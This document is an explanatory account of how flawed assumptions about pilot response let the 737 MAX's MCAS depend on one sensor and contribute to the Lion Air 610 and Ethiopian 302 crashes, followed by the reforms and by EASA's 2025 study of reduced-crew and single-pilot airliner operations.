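Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both accidents, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS, and the pilots had to stop it. Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate by mistake, but rated the hazard "major" rather than more severe because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the movement.

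Two reviews traced how this expectation entered the certification. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares Boeing's assumptions with the recorded flights. For *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined the certification documents.

### What MCAS did

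The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of the previous generation, the 737 NG, and have redesigned housings. Boeing found that these changes tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, so it altered the aerodynamics and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function of the flight control computer that tilted the stabiliser to bring the nose down. Without MCAS, the aircraft might not have met the Part 25 requirements for manoeuvring at high speed, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

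MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted:

1. The measured angle of attack passed a threshold, which varied with speed.
2. The stabiliser moved nose-down at up to 0.27 degrees per second until it reached a limit.
3. When the measured angle fell below the threshold, the stabiliser moved back.
4. If the pilots used the trim switches on their control wheels and the measured angle stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds.

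The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor's reading stayed falsely high, the stabiliser never moved back by itself, and MCAS activated again each time the pilots trimmed the nose up.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this protection for MCAS because pilots would be pulling back in the manoeuvres the system was designed to handle. As on the A300-600 at Nagoya, a push or pull on the column that normally stopped the automation failed to do so.

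### How its authority grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only if the aircraft was pulling a high g-load. After flight tests showed poor handling near the stall at low speed, Boeing decided in March 2016 to extend MCAS to cover it. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. It also removed the g-load condition, because an aircraft can stall at low speed without a high g-load. A false reading from one sensor was then enough to activate MCAS.

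The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing last updated its system safety assessment for revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in revision D but saw no need to update the assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. The FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing's engineers also did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version of it.

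The FAA was poorly placed to notice Boeing's wrong assumptions about pilot response. Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds, and it described MCAS across several documents. The FAA originally kept approval of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. There were also signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees who made these approvals.

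MCAS used the stabiliser to change how heavy the control column felt, a new purpose for that surface. The panel thought fully informed FAA specialists would probably have asked for a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators.

### Why one sensor was enough

Boeing classified unintended activation within the normal range of flight conditions as a major hazard, and gave the NTSB three reasons. It assumed that pilots would notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the extra force needed on the control column. It also assumed that they could return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim switches. Finally, it assumed that if the stabiliser kept moving, pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off the electric trim with two cutout switches.

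This reasoning is a form of crew credit, and it largely determined the design. If Boeing had graded unintended activation as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, because a single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's own design instructions called for engineers to try removing a hazard, or adding design features and warnings, before relying mainly on the pilots.

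Boeing graded the condition as hazardous when it occurred outside the normal range of the flight envelope, which limited its probability to 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1-in-1,000 probability that the aircraft would be outside that range, so the failure itself could have a probability of up to 10⁻⁴ (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷). The panel objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation.

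Boeing separately analyzed how failures combine across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing had already classified that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. A false reading from one sensor alone seemed less severe, but it was far more likely, and MCAS had made it much more dangerous.

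### The four-second assumption

FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before responding to certain malfunctions, to simulate an ordinary pilot's delay. This delay is often one second to recognise the problem and three seconds to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to design aircraft on the assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within those four seconds. MCAS could move the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily.

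The panel found no studies that supported these times. The three-second figure appears in autopilot guidance from 1968, when pilots watched less reliable autopilots more closely. FAA studies had found that private pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. In a NASA study, airline pilots also took much longer than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

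The flight data also contradict the figure. On Lion Air 610, the first automatic movement lasted ten seconds, and the crew used the trim switches only after it ended. On Ethiopian 302, it lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim about three seconds after it ended.

Boeing also assumed that the crew would restore the trim completely after each activation, which probably mattered more. It therefore concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one. But pilots needed longer to restore the trim than the system took to change it. With the flaps retracted, the pilots' switches moved the stabiliser at 0.2 degrees per second, so a pilot had to hold them for 12.5 seconds to undo a full movement of 2.5 degrees. If a pilot undid only 1 degree after the first activation, the stabiliser would be 4 degrees out of position after the second.

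### What the simulator tests left out

To check the grade, Boeing had pilots respond to unintended MCAS activation in an engineering simulator. The test team moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose go down, and felt the column become heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it did not simulate a false sensor reading because it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the activation, whatever its cause.

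The computers also use the angle of attack for the stall warning and to correct the airspeed and altitude readings. A falsely high reading on the captain's side therefore activates the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and makes the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. On the accident flights, these effects began around take-off, before the crew retracted the flaps and MCAS could operate. When MCAS began pushing the nose down, the pilots were already dealing with what looked like a stall, a faulty airspeed indicator or both.

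Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, describes two more gaps that Indonesian investigators found. The tests had not let the stabiliser move the full 2.5 degrees and had not included repeated activation. Boeing told the NTSB that it had tested movement to the maximum. Both accounts may be accurate if that test used the earlier limit. However, Boeing also had pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator after the 2016 change and kept the same grade.

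The Joint Authorities Technical Review also tried Boeing's engineering simulator and found that the manual trim wheel lacked realistic resistance. On the aircraft, the wheel becomes harder to turn as speed increases and as the stabiliser moves further out of position. A pilot in this simulator could not have discovered how hard the last step of the runaway stabiliser procedure might be.

A trial under paragraph 25.1302 might have revealed these effects. The aircraft's certificate listed the rule without exceptions, but Boeing and the FAA had applied it only to parts of the design. Boeing did not identify MCAS as needing to comply, so nobody designed human factors tests for it. The rules for modified aircraft also directed attention to the changed parts and those the changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were in neither group, even though MCAS now depended on them.

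### What three crews did

Three crews are known to have faced MCAS activating on false sensor data. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft the evening before it crashed and landed safely.

| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | Up to 59° |
| Response to the first activation | Countered it with electric trim | Countered it with electric trim | Partly countered it |
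| Cutout switches | Used after several activations | No recorded use | Used after the second activation, later apparently turned back on |
| Outcome | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

On the earlier Lion Air flight, the captain moved the switches to cutout, then back to normal, and the problem returned almost immediately. He moved them back to cutout, and the crew used the manual trim wheel for the rest of the flight. An off-duty pilot in the observer's seat helped them.

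For most of the flight, the crew of Lion Air 610 trimmed the nose back up after each MCAS activation. They also extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS. They had no indication of why the problem had gone away, and they retracted the flaps again. MCAS then activated more than 20 times in six minutes. Shortly before the crash, the captain handed control to the first officer, and the crew did not fully counter the last few activations.

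For several minutes, this crew trimmed as Boeing had assumed pilots would, but they did not recognise a runaway stabiliser. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise one from its continuous movement, whereas MCAS stopped after each activation and whenever the pilots trimmed. The trim wheel on a 737 also turns by itself in normal flight.

The Ethiopian pilots had received instructions about the hazard after the first accident, and they used the cutout switches. But they had not restored the trim first, so the aircraft stayed nose-heavy and they had to keep pulling on the column. With the electric trim off, only the manual wheel could move the stabiliser. The engines were still at take-off thrust, so the aircraft kept accelerating. The flight recorder shows two short nose-up trim movements about 32 seconds before impact, which means the switches were probably on again. Five seconds later, MCAS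 moved the stabiliser nose-down for the last time.

The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. It compared the accidents with Air France 447, where the alerts also failed to lead the crew to the right procedure.

Three encounters, two of which ended in crashes, are too few to give a precise failure rate. If these crews were typical, at least 13% of crews would fail to save the aircraft, at 95% confidence. The cabin pressure design described earlier allowed crews to fail only about once in 5,000 times. The figure for MCAS could be far above 13%, since the one crew that succeeded had a third pilot to help.

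### Design, maintenance, training or crew

Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610. According to Molloy's summary of their report in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), Boeing was the catalyst, but the accident would not have happened without the other factors. Creedy lists design and certification shortcomings, poor maintenance and pilot errors.

The maintenance failures were serious. A repair shop in the United States had miscalibrated the sensor, and mechanics fitted it the day before the accident. The captain of the previous flight told an engineer about the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, but did not mention the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches. According to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the investigators thought Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft,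 and found 31 pages missing from the October maintenance logs.

Safety assessments exist partly because mechanics make mistakes and sensors fail. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, said the report on the crash confirmed that Boeing had failed to make the design safe and that the FAA had overseen it inadequately. Less than five months after the Lion Air crash, a sensor from another source failed on another airline's aircraft.

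The dispute over Ethiopian 302 is sharper. According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) found that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, caused by the false reading. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) says the Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing and that American and French investigators strongly criticised the report.

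The investigators disagreed on three main points:

- **The sensor.** The Ethiopian bureau blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane.
- **Information for pilots.** The bureau said that crews had lacked documentation about MCAS. The NTSB called this misleading, because Boeing had informed all operators four months earlier.
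- **The crew.** The NTSB argued that the pilots could have recovered with the procedures available, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The French view is similar: the heading of the BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* lists inappropriate crew actions alongside MCAS.

The NTSB's position on the crew and its 2019 criticism of Boeing can both be right. A crew that reduced thrust, restored the trim and then used the cutout switches would probably have survived. But the "major" grade depended on ordinary crews recovering nearly every time, so showing that recovery was possible was not enough for certification. According to Aviation Week, regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots instructions but had not required formal training. Boeing had assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced on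 the NG, but the first officer had not flown an earlier 737 before the MAX.

American reviewers also disagreed about how much was wrong with certification in general. AIN's *Expert Panel Endorses Max Cert Process, Calls for Upgrades* (2020) reported that a committee appointed by the US transport department found the FAA's process generally effective. Claims Journal (2020) emphasised the same committee's criticism of decades-old assumptions about pilots. The committee recommended tests with several failures at once, flown by pilots who represent the eventual users.

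### Redesign and simulator training

The FAA's first remedy again relied on the crew. On 7 November 2018 it ordered a flight manual change that described the symptoms of a false sensor reading. It instructed pilots to use the existing runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the trim switches at cutout.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its life unless Boeing changed the design, according to documents that a US House committee published a year later. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. The FAA does not quantify crew error in certification, but it did so here to assess the risk of aircraft already in service. The risk was unacceptable even under that favourable assumption, but the aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

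The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States on 13 March 2019, three days after the second accident. Boeing then redesigned MCAS. According to Boeing, it now activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and can never move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the column. The FAA (2021) listed the original system's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesign.

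The FAA approved the changes to the design and training in November 2020. Pilots now had to train in a simulator before flying the MAX, with exercises that included a runaway stabiliser, the manual trim wheel and a false angle-of-attack reading after take-off. Boeing had sold the aircraft on the promise that 737 NG pilots would need no simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed it. Boeing had also removed a description of MCAS from the draft pilots' manual. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA's training specialists were therefore not fully aware of the function and could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn.

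The new training makes pilots more likely to respond correctly, but the redesign probably improves safety more because a single faulty sensor should no longer activate MCAS. Neither change tests whether the FAA's general assumptions about pilots are right.

### Recommendations on pilot response

The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. It asked the FAA to require manufacturers to reconsider every safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an uncommanded control movement. Manufacturers would have to account for all the alerts that could occur at the same time, and change the design, procedures or training where needed. This would apply to the 737 MAX and all other US-certified airliners. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and to require systems that help a crew with several alerts identify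 the most urgent action.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers justify the recognition and reaction times they assume for each failure, taking into account surprise and everything else happening in the cockpit. Test pilots would wait the validated time before responding to the failure. The review also advised the FAA to re-examine every "major" hazard whose main protection is the crew, to determine whether the hazard could be catastrophic. This would address how MCAS came to depend on one sensor.

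Congress addressed part of this problem in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. As the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains, the Act required the FAA to change how it delegates work to manufacturers and to review its human factors requirements. It also required manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks.

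The Act's provision on pilot response time is now in Title 49 of the U.S. Code. A manufacturer seeking a new or amended certificate for an airliner must show that it used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. Those assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or another technical method, and must account for scientific consensus. But the duty begins only on the day after the FAA issues regulations under another subsection of the same section of the Act. The April 2026 text still contained this condition and did not show whether the FAA had met it, so a reader would need to check whether the duty is binding yet.

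### Research and the rules in late 2026

The FAA had little research ready for such a requirement. Abbott (2021), the FAA's chief adviser on flight deck human factors, reported in *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities* that the agency was starting to review the literature on how quickly pilots respond to alerts. The agency also planned to study training and procedures that could reduce incorrect or late responses. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, by early 2023 the FAA had completed a preliminary review of its human factors rules and pilot-response assumptions to identify which changes should come first.

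The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed the accidents and made 15 of its own, including some on crew assumptions and response time. In December 2025, GAMA published *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests*, which gives manufacturers a method for choosing representative pilots.

The measures have different legal force, and some apply only to new designs.

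| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Revised 25.1309 and its circular | In force since 2024. The circular emphasises response times but sets no standard figure |
| Realistic response times under the 2020 Act | Law, but conditional on further FAA regulations |
| Limits on promises about pilot training | In force. Before the FAA sets the training, manufacturers may not offer related discounts, and any assurance needs a clear disclaimer |
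| Alerting systems that help crews set priorities | Required for new certificates since 27 December 2022, except where the application predates 27 December 2020 |
| Safety enhancements for the 737 MAX | Law, with deadlines that depend on certification of the 737-10 |
| Industry methods for error analysis and choosing pilots | Published guidance, which manufacturers may choose to follow |

The 737 MAX has an older type of alerting system. Boeing's enhancements include an additional calculated angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Newly built MAX aircraft must have the enhancements starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version, and nobody may fly a MAX without them starting three years after that certification.

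The revision of 25.1309 meets one of the panel's requests, which was for the FAA to replace guidance from 1988 that manufacturers could still use even though experts had recommended an update years earlier. Paragraph 25.1302 has not changed, although the transport department's committee had asked the FAA to consider removing the exclusion for errors in manual flying.

A requirement for realistic response times would have exposed the four-second assumption, but might not have prevented the Lion Air accident. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times, so they had enough time to act. They needed to recognise that one fault was causing several conflicting alerts. The NTSB addressed that problem more directly by recommending that safety assessments consider how all possible alerts affect pilots.

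## Europe's study of airliners flown by one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider airliners with one pilot at the controls for part or all of a flight. To approve such flights, EASA would have to decide whether one pilot with more automation is as safe as two pilots with the automation they have now. That means comparing one team of people and machines with another, which certification doesn't normally do.

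EASA commissioned a study of airliners flown by one pilot and published the results in June 2025. The researchers concluded that they could not show that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two.

### Two ways to reduce the crew

In extended minimum-crew operations, the aircraft has two pilots, and one flies alone during cruise while the other rests and may sleep. In single-pilot operations, the only pilot aboard flies from departure to arrival.

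Very long flights now carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns resting. With extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots might be enough, but the saving depends on the legal limits on pilots' working hours. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assumed these limits would not change and therefore expected no economic benefit.

European operating rules require two pilots on jet airliners. A separate design rule, paragraph 25.1523, requires the manufacturer to establish the smallest crew that can operate the aircraft safely, considering workload, access to the controls and the type of operation. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) point out in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* that the design rule could in principle allow a crew of one if the operating rule changed. Some small jets, such as the HondaJet,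 are already approved for a single pilot, but regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft.

Airline pilots are already sometimes alone at the controls, when the other pilot goes to the toilet or takes a "controlled rest", a nap in the cockpit of up to 45 minutes followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. Under the new concept, a pilot would be alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time.

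### What counted as equivalent

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the study, working with the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the consultancy Deep Blue. The European Union paid for it. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments.

The study used present-day flight with two pilots, including the occasional controlled rest, as its benchmark, without expressing it as an accident or error rate. It examined how 25 situations, such as a radio call, a storm ahead or an engine failure, would change if one pilot were resting. Where the second pilot now checks a decision, the study required an aircraft system or a procedure that could check it instead.

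An advantage of this method is that it doesn't require knowing how often two-pilot crews have accidents. It is less suited to a redesigned cockpit that makes some failures much rarer. Such a cockpit might be as safe overall even with weaker cross-checks, but that would be hard to show by comparing one situation at a time.

The manufacturers also withheld details of the systems they planned to use. Zon and Roelen repeatedly note that they could not estimate how well these systems would support the crew. Their negative conclusion therefore means that nobody had demonstrated equivalent safety. They did not measure how much more dangerous the new arrangement would be.

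The table shows the main things the second pilot does that would need a replacement.

| What the second pilot does | Possible replacement | Problem the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that a colleague is ill or drowsy | Sensors, a button to press regularly, visits by cabin crew | Slower or less accurate than a pilot in the next seat |
| Checks actions and decisions | Automatic checks, or the pilot's own | Automatic checks cover only predictable tasks, and people miss their own mistakes |
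| Shares the work in an emergency | More automation, or waking the other pilot | A pilot who has just woken may think poorly |
| Takes over during a toilet break | Waking the other pilot | The need may be too urgent to wait |

### If the only pilot at the controls falls ill

The value of a second pilot is clearest when the other pilot is incapacitated. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US accident data from 1980 to 1989, which include 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on scheduled airline flights. The other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The contrast is large, although 51 successes out of 51 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

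Aviation medicine even puts a number on this contribution. Under the "1% rule", a doctor may pass an airline pilot whose risk of incapacitation is up to 1% a year. The usual derivation is:

- A risk of 1% a year is about 10⁻⁶ per hour.
- The aircraft spends about a tenth of the flight in phases, mainly near the ground, where a sudden collapse could cause an accident.
- In those phases, the second pilot fails to take over successfully about 1 time in 100.
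- The accident rate is therefore about 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Safety assessments for equipment assume that the crew always succeed, while the medical rule assumes that they fail 1% of the time. With one pilot aboard and no automatic way to land, any incapacitation would probably be fatal, and the accident rate would be 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, a thousand times the limit. Simons and Maher (2025) argue that reduced crews would need a new way of assessing medical risk because the present one is based on a two-pilot cockpit.

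In cruise, the autopilot can keep the aircraft steady while the resting pilot returns, so detecting incapacitation immediately matters less than it does near the ground. The researchers asked for a monitoring system as good as a colleague at detecting it. They based that standard on a 1971 simulation in which pilots took 30 seconds to 4 minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice subtle incapacitation. A flight attendant checking every 15 minutes would notice after about seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

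Partial incapacitation is harder to detect and far more common. In the project's survey, 4,161 pilots provided information on incapacitation or impairment. On average, they had noticed a subtle case in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define "subtle", and the answers probably include ordinary severe tiredness. Even so, the reported rate of 2 × 10⁻³ per hour exceeds the certification limit for a minor failure condition. The researchers found no instrument that could detect every form of impairment, and they doubted that eye trackers would work reliably with sunglasses and changing light.

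Leaving one pilot at the controls while the other sleeps could undermine the existing safety assessment for loss of cabin pressure. At 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness after a rapid loss of pressure. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask within that time. If the pilot at the controls also made a mistake with the mask, nobody would be left to help. An automatic descent would reduce this danger, and the researchers assumed that the new designs would include it.

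### A simulator trial with the captain away

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The captain left the cockpit at the start of each scenario, and the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone.

In one scenario a passenger became ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack, while the weather closed the nearest large airport, Lisbon. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed over the Atlantic, one after the other. When the pilot flying called for help, the captain returned within a few minutes but could not act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. The delay was meant to represent the time needed to recover from sleep, although the captains had been waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar.

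The pilots rated their mental workload from 0 to 10 and answered questions about how well they understood the situation. The table gives typical scores for the pilot flying.

| Measure | Ill passenger | Hydraulic failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload before the captain resumed duty | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Mental workload afterwards | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Situation awareness before the captain resumed duty (higher is better) | 39.0 | 32.8 |
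| Situation awareness afterwards | 44.7 | 37.4 |
| Captains who helped before the 15 minutes were over | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Most pilots found the workload manageable during the medical emergency. During the hydraulic failures, two pilots rated their workload at the maximum and two others rated it zero. The autopilot kept working throughout, and several pilots said the scenario would have been much harder on an older Airbus. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because another alert sounded.

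The captains' behaviour casts doubt on the waiting period. They broke the rule in 11 of 18 runs, even though they had just read it and knew researchers were watching. Captains are legally responsible for the flight, so many would probably do the same in a real emergency, when they might still be half asleep.

The trial also shows how hard it is to judge cross-checking. One pilot missed a notice that Lisbon had closed, chose to divert there, and discovered the mistake only while going over the decision with the captain. Zon and Roelen cite this as evidence that a pilot deciding alone is vulnerable. But in another crew, it was the captain who missed the notice and initially chose Lisbon after returning to the cockpit.

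In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying chose an airport before the captain was back on duty, and in four of these the crew later changed it. The change was not always a clear improvement. Two crews switched to London, about an hour further away, although the aircraft's alert screen showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. They had calculated the landing distance without reverse thrust, which made the nearer runways look too short. The researchers could not determine whether the crews had left out reverse thrust deliberately.

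No crew flew the same scenarios with both pilots in the cockpit from the start, so the trial can show how a lone pilot makes mistakes, but not whether lone pilots make them more often than a normal crew does. Niedermeier and Buch present their results as qualitative because nine crews are too few to estimate how often a problem would occur.

### A simulator trial with real sleep

People are often slow and confused just after waking, a state known as sleep inertia. Earlier research reviewed for the project suggests it can last up to 35 minutes. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia” and Task 6*, tested its effects in an Airbus A320 simulator. They wanted ten crews to fly two versions of a flight, but could recruit only five, who flew one version each.

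The pilots arrived at three in the morning, and the simulated flight began at six. While the captain flew, the first officer slept in the cockpit with a sensor that recorded brain activity. In three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination had closed. An engine caught fire about three minutes later. For the other two crews, the fire came 40 minutes after the planned end of the rest period.

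Both groups of crews dealt with the fire at about the same speed. Those with a newly woken pilot pressed the fire button after 1.0 minute on average, and the rested crews after 0.9. The crews with a newly woken pilot took longer to clear the warning, mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but this step was not urgent.

Zon and Roelen report this as no difference in crew performance, which is true of the times but leaves out how one of the three interrupted crews achieved them. Its first officer was back in the cockpit but did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both pilots' work and checked it himself. The test was also fairly mild. Sleep recordings exist for two of the three newly woken pilots, and both woke from light sleep.

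The pilot who stayed awake may be the greater concern. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The experiment probably exaggerated the fatigue, because the pilots had slept for less than four hours and could not have coffee or food during the flight. It also did not compare them with two pilots awake together. But in a normal cockpit, a colleague can start a conversation or notice closed eyes. Some captains avoided moving around or calling the cabin so as not to wake the first officer.

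### NASA's comparison of three crews

NASA and the FAA had already made the direct comparison that the European trials lacked. Randall Bailey and colleagues at NASA published the results in 2017. Thirty-six airline pilots, in 18 crews, flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator under three arrangements: both pilots at the controls, one pilot resting at first, and one pilot alone throughout.

They faced six kinds of problem, including a hydraulic leak. NASA's researchers also analysed individual failures in more detail, in papers such as *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure* (Kramer, Etherington and colleagues) and *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure* (Etherington, Kramer and colleagues).

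Pilots flying alone reported a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews and rated safety and their own performance significantly lower. Yet the pilots overcame the failures under all three arrangements. According to Werfelman (2018), the researchers stressed that safe recovery depended heavily on pilots' ability to adapt, even when one was flying alone.

Both supporters and opponents of single-pilot flight can use these results. The US pilots' union ALPA says the study found single-pilot flight to be an unacceptable risk in an emergency. The pilots' ratings support that claim better than the outcomes do, since nobody crashed. But the outcomes are weak evidence of safety, because even if all 18 crews had faced the same failure alone and succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. The study also used a 737, which is designed for two pilots, so it provides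 little evidence about an aircraft designed for one.

### Why two-pilot flight is a difficult benchmark

Accidents are too rare to show whether a new crew arrangement is as safe as having two pilots. Suppose two-pilot airliners have one fatal accident in every 5 million flights. To show with 95% confidence that the new arrangement's rate was no higher, airlines would have to complete about 15 million flights with it without a fatal accident. At 1,000 flights a day, this would take 41 years. A comparison limited to cruise, where fewer accidents happen, would take even longer.

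Errors are much more common, but the ones that matter most for this comparison leave little trace. Suppose a first officer selects 11,000 feet instead of 10,000, the captain points it out, and the first officer corrects it. Neither files a report, and although the flight recorder may show two selections, they look the same as a change of plan. If the captain had missed the error and the aircraft had flown too high, there would probably be an official report. Safety records therefore include many of the errors that a second pilot missed but few of those that a second pilot caught.

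The second pilot's contribution also varies. At San Francisco, three pilots failed to notice the falling airspeed in time. A second pilot provides little protection against a misunderstanding that both pilots share, and a first officer may hesitate to correct a captain. At times, neither pilot is fully alert. Many pilots in the European survey said they had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so. An average two-pilot crew is safer than the crews in these examples, but a regulator would have to decide whether the new team should match the average crew or a tired one at four in the morning, when the resting periods would often fall.

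Researchers could learn more by planting errors in a simulator, such as a misheard altitude, and counting how many each arrangement catches. Observers on ordinary flights could also record every correction one pilot makes to another. Both methods would measure the cross-checking that a new system has to replace, though neither would produce an accident rate. EASA's AI guidance already describes a virtual co-pilot as an example of such a system, and researchers have begun to test AI assistants with pilots.

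### What the industry and the pilots want

Manufacturers argue that modern cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long parts of the cruise, given suitable procedures and training. Airbus has proposed a design that would also detect drowsiness, simplify the handling of failures and allow safe toilet breaks. Matessa, Strybel and colleagues claim in *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO* that smaller crews could save money while keeping flights safe if airlines introduced them properly. The paper's lead author worked for the avionics company Rockwell Collins. Harris (2023) says in *Single-Pilot Airline Operations* that most major manufacturers and avionics suppliers are working on single-pilot aircraft.

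The best argument for extended minimum-crew operations is that planned rest could replace some unplanned sleep. A pilot who slept for 99 minutes, the average in the uninterrupted A320 flights, might be more alert for the landing than one who had struggled to stay awake all night. The trial was inconclusive on this point. One of the two rested first officers was less tired than the captain afterwards, and the other was equally tired. The benefit could disappear if airlines used the extra rest to schedule longer flights with fewer pilots.

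Airlines have shown interest but been cautious in public. Reuters reported in 2021 that Cathay Pacific was working with Airbus on reduced crews for the A350, and that Lufthansa had taken part in the work but had no plans to use it. The airline association IATA was in the European project's consultation group, along with manufacturers and pilots' associations (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement*).

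Pilot unions oppose both concepts. ALPA cites emergencies such as the Hudson River ditching in 2009, in which two pilots shared the work. That case counts against single-pilot flight, but much less against extended minimum-crew operations, because both engines failed shortly after take-off, when both pilots would still be at the controls. The unions have a stronger case on fatigue and incapacitation, where the European results largely support them. They also have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots.

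Roelen and van Droogenbroeck found a problem with flights that have only one pilot aboard, which no one involved has solved. If the pilot collapsed near the ground, the aircraft would have to detect it almost at once and then fly and land by itself. An aircraft that could do this would be nearly autonomous, and the pilot would mostly monitor it in case an unexpected decision was needed. A person on the ground could help, but would depend on a secure radio link and might be as bored as the pilot.

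### EASA's plans after the study

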